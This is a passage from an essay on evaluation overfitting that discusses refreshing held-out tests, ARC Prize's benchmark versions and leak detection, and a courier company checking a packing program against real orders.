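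A shifted test, like any held-out test, is unfair if it falls outside the target distribution. If the evaluator uses the shift during the search, the shift becomes part of the known distribution. This is useful if the shift reflects real conditions, but it leaves nothing unfamiliar for the final test.

### Refreshing the tests

New tests from the same distribution remove score gains due to luck and memorised answers, but they do not reduce uncertainty overfitting. Reducing it requires tests that reflect new conditions. Co-evolved tests can change as the candidates improve, but only in ways that the test writer can produce.

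ARC Prize plans to release a new benchmark version about once a year to replace tasks that developers have had time to fit. Each version requires new designs and new trials with people, and its scores are not comparable with the previous version's. A version may also be useful only briefly. The best commercial model scored 0.50% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at their release in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using note-keeping software, at a cost of $26,000. Because the private games differ from the public ones, this result is better evidence of general ability than the rise on ARC-AGI-2.

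The semi-private games can also leak, because the foundation has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. It requires the companies to delete the data, and it watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores, which could indicate a leak. This check works only if models score higher on the public games. In its April 2026 report, the foundation describes the public games as easier, but in its newer testing policy it describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. If the policy is right, a leak would raise the semi-private score, which is already higher, and widen the gap.

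### Measuring performance in use

Ofria's final remedy does not require a model of the target distribution, because the cases come from real use. It suited his experiment unusually well because he wanted to control the replication rate itself, his system could measure that rate immediately, and a fast organism did no harm before its removal.

The courier company would have a harder time detecting failures. If it measures only the number of crates, it may not notice that a program damages parcels until customers complain. If a program ruins only one order in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and each failure harms a real customer.

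The company can reduce this risk by running the new program on real orders while still packing them as the old program proposes. This works because software can count the crates a proposed packing would use. It works less well for a robot controller, whose actions change the situations it meets next. In both cases, conditions keep changing. A program that packed the summer's orders well may do badly at Christmas, so the company has to keep measuring the program's performance for as long as it uses it.
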